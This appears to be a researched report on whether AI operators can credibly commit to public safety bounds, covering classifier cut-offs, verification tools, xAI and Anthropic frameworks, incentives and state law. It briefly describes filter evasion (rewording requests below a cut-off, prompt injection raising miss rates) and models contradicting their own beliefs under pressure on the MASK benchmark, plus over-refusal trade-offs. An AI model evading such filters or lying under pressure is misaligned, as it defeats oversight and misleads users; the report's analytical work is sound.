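# Public safety bounds on AI model behaviour: whether operators can credibly commit to them, and how outsiders could check

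## What a public safety bound is and what checking it requires

A public safety bound is a limit that an AI system's operator (whoever runs it and controls its settings) publicly states on how the system may behave or how loose its safeguards may be. For example, the operator might promise that a chatbot will refuse at least 95% of requests for help with weapons, or that a safety filter will never be looser than a stated level. Users, regulators and rival companies may have reason to check such a promise, but most of them cannot see the settings, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) or the questions used to test it.

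The rest of this report uses one example. An operator places a safety classifier in front of its chatbot. The classifier is a separate model that gives each request a harm score from 0 to 1. It blocks every request that scores at or above a cut-off, t, and lets the rest through. The operator publicly promises that t will never exceed 0.7 but does not publish t itself, which might be 0.62 today.

Real filters work in much the same way. OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, with higher values for higher confidence. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a filter almost identical to the running example. The filter used Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment a developer specifies, placed in front of a small open chatbot. Jev gave "How do I best choke an opponent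 in Judo?" a score of 0.88 and "How do I snipe a local politician?" a score of 0.47. With a cut-off of 0.7, the filter would block the judo question and pass the one about shooting a politician.

The system makes a false refusal when it blocks a harmless request, such as the judo question, and a missed refusal when it lets through a request it should have blocked, such as the sniping question. Raising t reduces false refusals but increases missed ones, and lowering it does the reverse. At a cut-off of 0.50, Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter refused 10.8% of a set of safe prompts, and the system answered 7.5% of a matching set of unsafe ones. At 0.765, the filter refused only 4.0% of the safe prompts, but the system answered 14.5% of the unsafe ones. An operator whose customers complain about false refusals therefore has a continuing reason to raise t, and the promise of 0.7 would have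 ruled out the 0.765 setting. A better classifier can reduce both errors at once, though Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, found in a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA that some classifiers catch more unsafe content but also block more benign content.

A harm score is usually the classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be unsafe, not of how severe the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the filters on its Gemini models, gives an example of two sentences about a robot. The one with "punched me" may be scored as more probably unsafe than the one with "slashed me up", although a reader might think the slashing is worse. A limit of 0.7 on t therefore doesn't guarantee that the most harmful requests are blocked first.

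### Which direction is stricter

Lowering a "refusal threshold" can mean making a model refuse less or making it refuse more, depending on the writer. Some writers use the threshold to mean strictness, so lowering it loosens the filter. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) uses similar language in this sense, saying that GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted security professionals, "lowers the refusal boundary" for legitimate work. TheHiveryIQ's *Refusal Ledger*, a vendor's page for a product that would record changes to refusal settings, gives a hypothetical operator's promise that "we will not lower thresholds below X", where a lower threshold also means a laxer filter.

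On a harm score, by contrast, a higher threshold is more permissive. Google's highest blocking threshold, "block only high", blocks the least of any setting except off. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe requests to models that take both images and text, likewise reports that raising the detector's threshold reduces false refusals and lets more unsafe requests through. The word "conservative" is also used in opposite senses. In that paper, a higher threshold makes the detector "more conservative in rejecting requests", meaning more permissive, while TheHiveryIQ uses "conservative" for a cautious setting.

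This confusion could make a promise meaningless. Suppose the operator in the running example pledged never to lower its threshold below 0.7, and a regulator took this as a guarantee of strictness. If the score measures harm, the operator could set t to 1.0, block almost nothing, and still keep its pledge.

From here on, "cut-off" means t, the score at or above which the classifier blocks, so a higher cut-off blocks less. A "refusal floor" is a promise that refusals will not fall below some level. An operator can state it as a minimum refusal rate or, as in the running example, as a maximum cut-off.

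### Setting bounds and behaviour bounds

A setting bound limits a parameter, as in "The cut-off is at most 0.7". A behaviour bound limits what the system does, as in "The system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions". An operator can meet a setting bound without limiting the system's behaviour. For example, if it kept the cut-off at 0.7 but swapped in a classifier that scored every request at 0.1, the filter would block nothing.

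Less extreme changes have large effects too. The table below uses invented scores for ten dangerous requests, with t fixed at 0.7 throughout.

| Situation | Harm scores of ten dangerous requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.72, 0.55 | 9 of 10 |
| New classifier, same requests | 0.80, 0.77, 0.75, 0.73, 0.70, 0.66, 0.63, 0.59, 0.57, 0.40 | 5 of 10 |
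| Original classifier, more obliquely worded requests | 0.91, 0.83, 0.76, 0.69, 0.66, 0.61, 0.52, 0.48, 0.37, 0.30 | 3 of 10 |

The new classifier ranks the ten requests in the same order as the old one but scores each 0.15 lower, so the operator would have to lower t to 0.57 to block nine of them again. OpenAI warns customers of its moderation service that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

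Measured rates depend on which requests are tested. With the cut-off at 0.50, Cognetti and Krishnamachari's system answered 0.4% of the prompts in AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, but 7.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which its makers wrote as close counterparts to safe ones. Jev's average score was 0.98 on AdvBench and 0.87 on the unsafe XSTest prompts, so many more of the XSTest prompts scored near the cut-off. An operator free to choose the test set could truthfully report either figure. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also chose a cut-off that kept false refusals within 10% on one part of their prompts, but the same cut-off gave 14.0% on the rest. This was a single split with few safe prompts, so the size of the gap means little, but the gap arose even though both samples came from the same collection.

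A behaviour bound is closer to what the public cares about, and it also counts the chatbot's own refusals. Without any filter, the chatbot in the Jev study failed to answer about 27% of the harmful prompts. But a behaviour bound needs more definitions. Someone has to specify which questions are restricted, how often each will come up, and what counts as an answer, and these details could decide whether a promise of "fewer than 1 in 20" holds. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a prompt as answered if the delivered response contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases. When one of them read a random sample of 40 such responses to harmful prompts, six were safe.

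A setting bound is easier to check, because it only requires one number to be at most 0.7. But it gives the public real protection only if the operator also keeps the classifier unchanged or promises something about how well the classifier works.

### The links between the promise and the behaviour

For the promise in the running example to protect anyone, five things have to hold together:

1. The public statement has to be definite. It must name the classifier and its version, the products and customers it covers, and the dates between which it applies. Operators do change these things: Anthropic says of the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 that they might change in response to feedback and experience.
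2. The recorded setting has to agree with the statement. The value of t in the operator's configuration must be at most 0.7 at every moment, including the nights and weekends when no auditor is looking. There may also be many values to check. Google lets each developer choose a threshold for each category of harm, and for recent Gemini models the default is off, although separate protections against core harms such as child endangerment always apply.
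3. The running software has to use the recorded setting. A configuration file can contain 0.7 while the program that handles requests reads a different file or loads an older classifier. Outsiders who reach a model over the internet cannot tell which model is serving them and may be getting a cheaper one, as Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out. Hardware attestation, a statement signed by a chip about the code it has loaded, addresses this link.
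4. The traffic has to pass through the software. A correctly configured classifier does nothing for requests that take another route.
5. The resulting behaviour has to be what the public was led to expect. That depends on the quality of the classifier, the requests that people send and the chatbot's own refusals.

The traffic link failed at Anthropic for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on a risk assessment the company published in August 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no list of suspicious exchanges to review. Anthropic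 later searched the transcripts with another model, had staff read the ones that remained unexplained, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A public limit on the cut-off would have held for that whole period, because the filter stopped working without any change to the cut-off.

Some exceptions are deliberate. OpenAI gives verified security professionals versions of its models with fewer restrictions, which is sensible because defenders need help with work that looks like an attack. An operator with such a programme can still make an honest promise about its filter, as long as it states which users the promise doesn't cover.

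A verifier who has evidence about one link still knows little about the others. For example, a verifier with a mathematical proof that the recorded t is below 0.7 may not know whether the software reads that value. Even a good result on a thousand test questions doesn't establish what the setting will be tomorrow.

### What each side keeps secret, and why

A verifier with full access to everything could check most of these links directly. Operators refuse such access for reasons of varying strength.

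The exact cut-off, t, is useful to someone who can also estimate scores, since that person can reword a request until it scores just below t. It is less useful alone, and an attacker can find it roughly by sending many requests and noting which ones get through. Operators also like to adjust their filters without announcing it. Anthropic, for instance, describes a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests that its classifiers block out of caution, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. On a harm score, a wider margin means a lower cut-off. Publishing a ceiling of 0.7 appeals to operators in large part because it leaves room for such adjustments.

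The case for guarding weights is stronger. A thief with a copy of the chatbot's weights could run it without the classifier, and then no promise about t would matter. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could test as many rewordings as they liked offline until one scored under the limit. Anthropic describes controls on outgoing network traffic that it hopes will eventually make it very difficult to copy weights out before somebody notices.

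System prompts are the standing instructions an operator places before the user's input. They can reveal how a product works and the wording of rules an attacker would like to get around. Operators differ on whether to publish them, and Anthropic publishes its own.

User data is secret because it belongs to other people. Conversations contain medical, legal and commercial information, and an operator cannot give them to an auditor just because they would be good evidence. Under zero data retention, the operator itself keeps no record of them, so an auditor who arrives a month later can see even less than the operator could. OpenAI says it may restrict access to its more permissive cyber models for uses of this kind, where it has little visibility.

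Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. An operator that knew the questions could train its classifier on them, or block their exact wording, and score perfectly without changing how its system handles any other dangerous request. Questions about weapons may also be unsafe to publish. But auditors have to send the questions to the operator's system to run the test, so each question becomes somewhat less useful after its first use.

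Balan and colleagues describe the conflict as a trade-off between regulators' demands for openness and the industry's wish for privacy, and they look to cryptography for a way to check facts about things that stay hidden. The more elaborate methods include zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. These methods rely partly on two simple tools.

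### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a digital file of any size. With SHA-256, a common formula, the string is 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character of the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Our operator could publish the hash of its classifier in January. In June, an auditor could compute the hash of the file the operator presents and compare the two. A match shows that the operator has presented the January file, but not that this file is the one handling requests.

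A hash hides a large file well, but not a number with few possible values, because anyone can hash each value and see which one matches. If t has two decimal places and lies between 0 and 0.70, there are only 71 values to try. An operator that wants to fix t without revealing it must therefore mix in a long random number before hashing. Publishing the resulting hash is a simple form of cryptographic commitment, which lets the operator disclose t later but not change it unnoticed.

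A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after collecting many signed ones. If our operator signs the sentence "t is at most 0.7 for the classifier with this hash, from 1 January", it cannot plausibly claim in June that it said 0.8.

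The signature does not make the sentence true, and it does not stop the operator from signing a second sentence with a different limit and showing one to the regulator and the other to its customers. Both signatures would be valid. Outsiders would discover the contradiction only if the regulator and the customers compared copies, or if the operator had to enter every signed statement in a single public log.

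## Bounds that AI companies have published and how they have held

### xAI's two numeric limits

The 1-in-20 limit used above as an example of a behaviour bound comes from the Risk Management Framework of xAI (2025), the company that makes the Grok models. The framework set two numeric conditions for deploying a system. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its "dishonesty rate" on a test called MASK had to stay below 1 in 2. In a draft that February, xAI (2025) had promised an updated version within three months, but the final text came out on 20 August, six months after the draft.

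Outsiders could check the MASK limit much more easily than the limit on restricted questions. MASK is a public benchmark, so anyone with access to a Grok model could run a test close to xAI's. The restricted questions belong to an internal set that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and only xAI can say how its models score on it.

### The dishonesty limit

MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The tester records the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

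| Model | Dishonesty rate | Below 1 in 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.20, single-agent mode | 27% | Yes, on a modified MASK |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.9% | Not comparable, because the grading changed |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for its cloud customers. The others come from xAI's model cards, the safety reports that a developer publishes with a model. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. xAI published the card later, on the same day as the framework.

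The first clear breach came six days after that. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". But it acknowledged in the same card that customers could use it as a general-purpose chat model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that the limit had no exception for particular uses or capabilities. The objection seems right. xAI had written the limit as a condition for deployment, and the card did not mention that the model had exceeded it.

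xAI published the score, so the breach was not fully silent, but readers had to know the limit and compare the two themselves.

Later scores look better, though the test also changed. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a modified version of MASK. It gave no score for the multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the model work together, because MASK's instructions interfered with those of the individual agents. xAI offered this mode without a measurement even though its limit applied to deployment. By August 2026 the company's cards carried the name SpaceXAI. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* used "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The correction is sensible, but readers can't tell from the card how Grok 4.6 would have scored on the test in the original promise.

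Even full compliance with xAI's two thresholds would have been weak evidence that a model was safe. A model could contradict its own beliefs on 49% of the questions and still pass, and the LessWrong post called both thresholds near-meaningless.

### The limit on restricted questions

There is less published evidence on the 1-in-20 limit. In the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, xAI gave no score on the restricted questions, but reported that the model answered 0.00 of the requests in a different set, which covers serious crimes in general. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company built that set by writing requests with clear criminal intent and translating them into several languages, which gave thousands of requests in total. Another model graded the replies. A low answer rate on these requests doesn't establish how a model handles technical biology questions whose wording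 gives no sign of intent.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) comes closest to a direct answer. The company tested the input filter, which screens requests before the model sees them, and reported how often it missed a restricted one:

| Requests | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 0% |
| With prompt injection | 20% | 12% |

Prompt injection means adding text designed to override the system's instructions. On plain requests, the filter alone kept the system under 1 in 20. Under prompt injection, the filter missed up to 1 in 5 requests, although the model behind it may have refused some of those. Whether xAI kept its promise therefore depends on whether "restricted queries" included those with prompt injection, which the framework did not specify.

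xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) replaced the figures with a statement that the filter refused "almost all direct requests" for restricted knowledge. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI gave figures again, reporting that the model refused 100% of the dangerous requests in both its biology and chemistry suites, compared with 97.9% and 96.7% for Grok 4.5. All four figures would satisfy a 1-in-20 limit. But these suites are also internal, and the company did not say whether they are linked to the questions built with SecureBio or how many questions they contain, so a reader cannot tell how strong the evidence from a perfect score is.

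An outside test of the same model produced a very different figure. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, gave Grok 4.6 a mixture of red-team tasks, which it should refuse, and routine tasks, which it should complete. According to xAI, the model refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model in the comparison exceeded 50% on both. LatchBio combined the two rates with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low, so a model that refused everything would score zero.

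LatchBio's 59.2% and SpaceXAI's 100% could both be accurate. LatchBio tested agents working through tasks, whereas SpaceXAI's suites use individual queries, and the two organisations may also draw the line between acceptable and dangerous work in different places. If xAI's old limit had still been in force, the company could have cited its own suites as evidence that it was meeting the limit, and a critic could have cited LatchBio's to argue that it was not. They could not have settled the dispute from the wording of the promise.

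LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* also found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, whereas the other models tested relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. SpaceXAI runs additional filters for Grok 4.6 only on "some deployment surfaces". For a system like this, a promise about the filter's cut-off would cover very little of what stops dangerous requests.

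xAI ran the tests behind nearly all the figures in its cards. It did give outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to probe its refusals and to look for deceptive behaviour, but the scores it published are its own, mostly from the final version. An exception in the Grok 4.6 card is a test of refusals on radiological and nuclear questions by Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, which put the model at 97.9%.

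### How the limits disappeared

xAI (2025) kept both numbers when it reissued the framework in December. It also wrote that a deployment's expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified. With that clause, a score over the limit no longer clearly ruled out a release.

The version in force since 30 June 2026 contains neither limit. xAI (2026) now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", with an unspecified safety margin, and gives no reason for dropping the numbers. In the Grok 4.6 card, it says the model is below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dangerous knowledge and cites the June text, which states no such thresholds. In November, *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* (The News International) reported that a limited rollout of the next model was days away. Unless xAI restores the limits,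 no published number will apply to that model.

### Anthropic's comparison with its own past

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals and expected protections. In it, the company promises safeguards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Those classifiers were filters that Anthropic trained using a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The company adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers adapt. It updated the roadmap's goals in October 2026, but the passage with this promise dates from February.

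The two statements are compatible. Suppose attackers get past the first classifiers in 2% of attempts one year and, with better methods, in 30% the next. If a new classifier lets through 25% of attempts in the second year, it is more robust than the old ones and Anthropic has kept its commitment, but the public is far less well protected than before. xAI's 1-in-20 limit would reveal that decline if applied to current attacks.

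Checking a comparative promise requires keeping the old classifier and running the same attacks on both versions, which Anthropic can do. In 2026 it built an automated red-teaming system, software that searches for ways around its filters, and compared it with participants in its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. The same method could show whether each generation was harder to break than the last, but the roadmap reports only how the software compared with the humans.

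Outsiders would need Anthropic's help to repeat any of this, since they have neither the old classifiers nor the full text of the roadmap. The company removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the complete version to full-time staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors.

Anyone comparing classifiers also has to assume that they are running, but the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filtering of contractor traffic had not yet ended when the company published the February passage.

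### What exemptions do to a bound

Anthropic's listed protections include exempting trusted users from the classifiers. xAI's 2025 frameworks likewise allowed the company to answer restricted requests from "vetted, highly trusted users", such as safety auditors and large enterprise customers, and to answer anyone if the information was easily available elsewhere. Its December 2025 and June 2026 texts add that xAI may make a model's full functionality available only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies.

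Like security professionals, vaccine researchers may need answers that a filter would block, and an evaluator cannot measure what a model is capable of if the safeguards keep interrupting. SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted configuration of Grok 4.6 for that purpose. But an exemption changes what the bound describes, as an invented example shows:

| Users | Dangerous requests | Answered | Answer rate |
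|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Exempt | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 118 | 11.8% |

In the same month of traffic, the operator keeps its 1-in-20 promise for ordinary users but breaks it for the system as a whole. Some requests that look dangerous from an ordinary user are legitimate from an exempt one, so the 11.8% figure overstates the harm. How much it overstates the harm depends on how the operator vets exempt users, which the bound does not cover.

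The problem is worse when a company sells versions of a model with different safeguards, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.4-Cyber. A tester with an ordinary account can test only the ordinary version, so a promise about "our models" could pass every test and still be false of a version the tester has never seen. Besides naming the versions and users that the bound covers, the operator could publish the number of exempt accounts. Outsiders could then notice if an exception for a few laboratories had grown to cover thousands of customers.

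The exemption for easily available information is harder to define, because it requires a judgement about each question. An operator could apply it after the model has answered, to remove an embarrassing answer from the count.

### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause its own development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It made this pledge in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

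The company argued that a pause by one developer could make things worse. If others carried on with weaker protections, they would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Critics objected that the pledge mattered most when stopping would hurt the company, and that a pledge it could drop at that point was never much of a commitment. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, titled its report "The end of voluntary pauses".

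Anthropic may well be right about the effect of pausing alone, but it already had competitors when it made the pledge. Anyone who relied on the pledge was entitled to expect that the company had taken them into account.

Still, Anthropic withdrew its pledge openly. It replaced one public text with another, so customers, staff and governments knew they could no longer count on a pause. In a silent breach, the company would have left the pledge in place and carried on training without the safeguards, and outsiders might never have found out. xAI also removed its numeric limits openly, since the new framework is public, but a reader would have to compare the two versions to notice. Anthropic's roadmap has a dated log of changes. These include moving a deadline from May to September 2026, with the reason given, and retiring a goal on training its model Claude in line with its published principles,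 which the company did in October while it reconsidered its alignment goals.

A log of this kind lets outsiders see when a company gradually weakens its promises, though it doesn't stop the company from doing so. That visibility matters more now that some laws refer to these frameworks.

### Scores across the industry

Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, the voluntary commitments that AI companies began making to the White House in 2023. They built a detailed scoring scheme from the commitments and applied it to what the companies had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The average score was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

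The scores are based on what companies disclose, so a company with excellent security would score badly if it published nothing about it. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies leave their weights exposed, and better evidence that outsiders had almost no way to know whether companies were keeping this commitment.

Later promises are longer and more specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including xAI and Anthropic. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management standards in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. No company scored above 50% on its deployment measures, the safeguards around a model in use, and none proved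 that its measures would be enough to meet its own thresholds.

The percentages depend on the choice of weights, and a nuclear plant is arguably a demanding model for a young industry. The missing proof is harder to excuse, because the companies set the thresholds themselves. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, found the same gap when it compared company frameworks in 2025. xAI listed safety training, system prompts and filters as safeguards, but did not explain how it would adjust any of them if a score came near the limit.

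### Which promises anyone could check

AI companies' published promises are numeric (they give a figure), comparative (they use another system as the benchmark) or, most often, descriptive (they rely on words such as "acceptable" or "adequate"). In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, xAI had set numeric thresholds, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mainly described in words the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards or a halt. The institute found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

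| Promise | Type | What a check requires | Could outsiders do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: dishonesty below 1 in 2 on MASK (dropped by June 2026) | Numeric | The public questions, access to each version of the model and xAI's grading rules | Approximately |
| xAI: answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions (dropped by June 2026) | Numeric | The internal question set and a rule for what counts as an answer | Only with substitute questions |
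| Anthropic: safeguards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers | Comparative | Old and new classifiers, and the same attacks on both | No |
| Anthropic: a pause without adequate safeguards (dropped in February 2026) | Descriptive | Knowledge of internal training and an agreed meaning of "adequate" | No |
| xAI: release only at acceptable risk (current) | Descriptive | xAI's unpublished criteria | No |

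A test using substitute questions could still provide evidence about whether xAI met its 1-in-20 limit. If xAI's model had answered half of a large set of plainly restricted questions, the company would have found it hard to maintain that the rate on its own set was below 5%. A result near the limit would not show whether xAI had met it, because the questions differ and because distinguishing a rate of 4% from one of 6% requires many questions.

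To check a comparative promise, outsiders need access to both classifiers, which an operator could provide by letting an auditor attack them on its premises. Anthropic has a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights, which would help show that the auditor was testing the right model. Even full access would not settle whether an operator had kept a descriptive promise, because two honest auditors could look at the same records and disagree about whether a risk was acceptable.

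Anyone can easily check some commitments in Anthropic's roadmap, such as its promise to publish a policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators by 15 December 2026. But a promise to publish a document does not limit what a model will answer.

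## What gives an operator reason to keep a promise

Suppose the operator in the running example promises in January that t will never exceed 0.7. By December its customers are complaining about false refusals, and raising t to 0.8 would be worth $5 million. The January promise is credible only if the operator will still have a reason to keep it in December.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed it for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect houses there. Once people have built houses, however, its best course is to protect them, and people who foresee this build despite the announcement. An AI operator has a similar reason to break its promise once customers have signed up, or regulators have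 held back, because of it. This harms the operator too, since people who expect a breach will disregard even a sincere promise.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling described making a promise credible by arranging in advance a penalty for breaking it. In his example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Refusing to go higher may not convince the seller. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000, any higher price would bring the buyer's total cost above $21,000, which is more than the house is worth. The seller has to know about the bet for it to work. Schelling later observed that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits because they allow others to rely on its promises.

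Oliver Williamson applied the idea to trade between firms in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He compared what a firm puts at stake to a hostage, which it hands over and loses if it breaks the deal. A good hostage is valuable to the giver but worth little to the holder, who may otherwise be tempted to keep it on a pretext. Our operator could deposit $50 million with an escrow agent and agree to forfeit it if an auditor found t above 0.7. The forfeited money should not go to the auditor or a rival, since either would then profit from a false accusation.

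### When breaking the promise pays

Let G be the operator's gain from a breach, p the chance that someone detects it, and L the operator's loss if caught. A risk-neutral operator, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, keeps its promise when

G ≤ p × L

If an operator would gain $5 million (G) by breaking a promise and lose $50 million (L) if caught, the probability of being caught (p) must be at least 10% for the expected loss to match the gain. At 5%, the expected loss is only $2.5 million, so breaking the promise is profitable. Doubling either p or L would raise the expected loss to $5 million, enough to cancel the gain.

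This assumes that nobody punishes an honest operator by mistake. If a check wrongly accuses honest operators with probability f, a breach raises the risk of punishment by only p − f, and the condition becomes G ≤ (p − f) × L. If f is 4%, p has to reach 14% in the example. The condition also covers only deliberate breaches. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic appears to have been an accident, and for accidents a larger L mainly gives the operator a reason to check its own systems.

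The prospect of losing repeat customers can create the loss L without any fine. Suppose customers who value the promise bring in $5 million of profit a year and would leave for good if they learned of a breach. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that income is worth $50 million today, the same L as before. If the operator expects to lose those customers in two years anyway, the income is worth only about $8.7 million, and p must be at least 58% to give the operator reason to keep the promise. Reputation therefore restrains a company less if it expects the next two years to decide who wins the market.

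How strongly reputation motivates an operator also depends on who is harmed. Customers who complained about false refusals may be glad that t has gone up, while the likely victims of a missed refusal have often never paid the operator. The threat of losing customers works best when those customers are businesses that would be blamed for the chatbot's answers.

### What verification, law and notice periods change

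Verification raises p, the probability that a broken promise is detected, while law and reputation raise L, the operator's loss if it is caught. Neither deters an operator from breaking a promise if the other is zero.

Neither stops an operator from openly withdrawing its promise, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge, because there is then no breach to detect. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for example by having new economic rules take effect only after two years. An operator could similarly promise 90 days' notice before loosening its limit, which would give customers time to leave and regulators time to object.

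A contract can entitle business customers to a refund if the operator loosens the limit early. But a contract protects only the parties to it, and customers who want fewer refusals can agree to waive it. A statute can set a limit that the operator has no power to withdraw. The American state laws now in place are mostly weaker, because they hold developers to limits the developers write themselves.

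### The law in December 2026

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

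Exceeding the 0.7 limit is therefore a violation if our operator put the limit in its framework, but not if the limit is only in a blog post. A separate rule bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. An operator that wrote "our biological weapons filter is set at 0.7 or below" while knowing that t was 0.8 could break that rule wherever it published the sentence. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The act does not cover a company that only runs a chatbot on somebody else's model.

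An employee is the person most likely to reveal a breach. SB 53 doesn't require an audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but nearly all the events that count involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer that quietly set a cut-off too high would not have to report it. The act does bar retaliation against staff who manage these risks and report a violation to the state's attorney general. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full text for five years, which could help a later investigation.

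SB 53 does little to stop a developer from openly withdrawing a commitment. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a looser limit a month after it took effect. xAI gave no reason in its June 2026 framework for dropping its two numeric limits. That complied with SB 53 only if the change was not material or the company published a justification elsewhere.

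The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Under the act, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise developers and can make rules. But legislators dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

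Illinois did the most to raise p. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, made it the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to the technology reseller Carahsoft. The maximum penalties match New York's. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

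Under each of the three laws, only the state attorney general can seek penalties. A customer or rival who found a breach could report it but could not sue under them.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever they have promised. Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, and use it to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework, follow it and share it with the European Commission's AI Office. Breaking one of these commitments does not automatically infringe the Act, but it weakens the provider's evidence of compliance. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself. Fines, available since August 2026, can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

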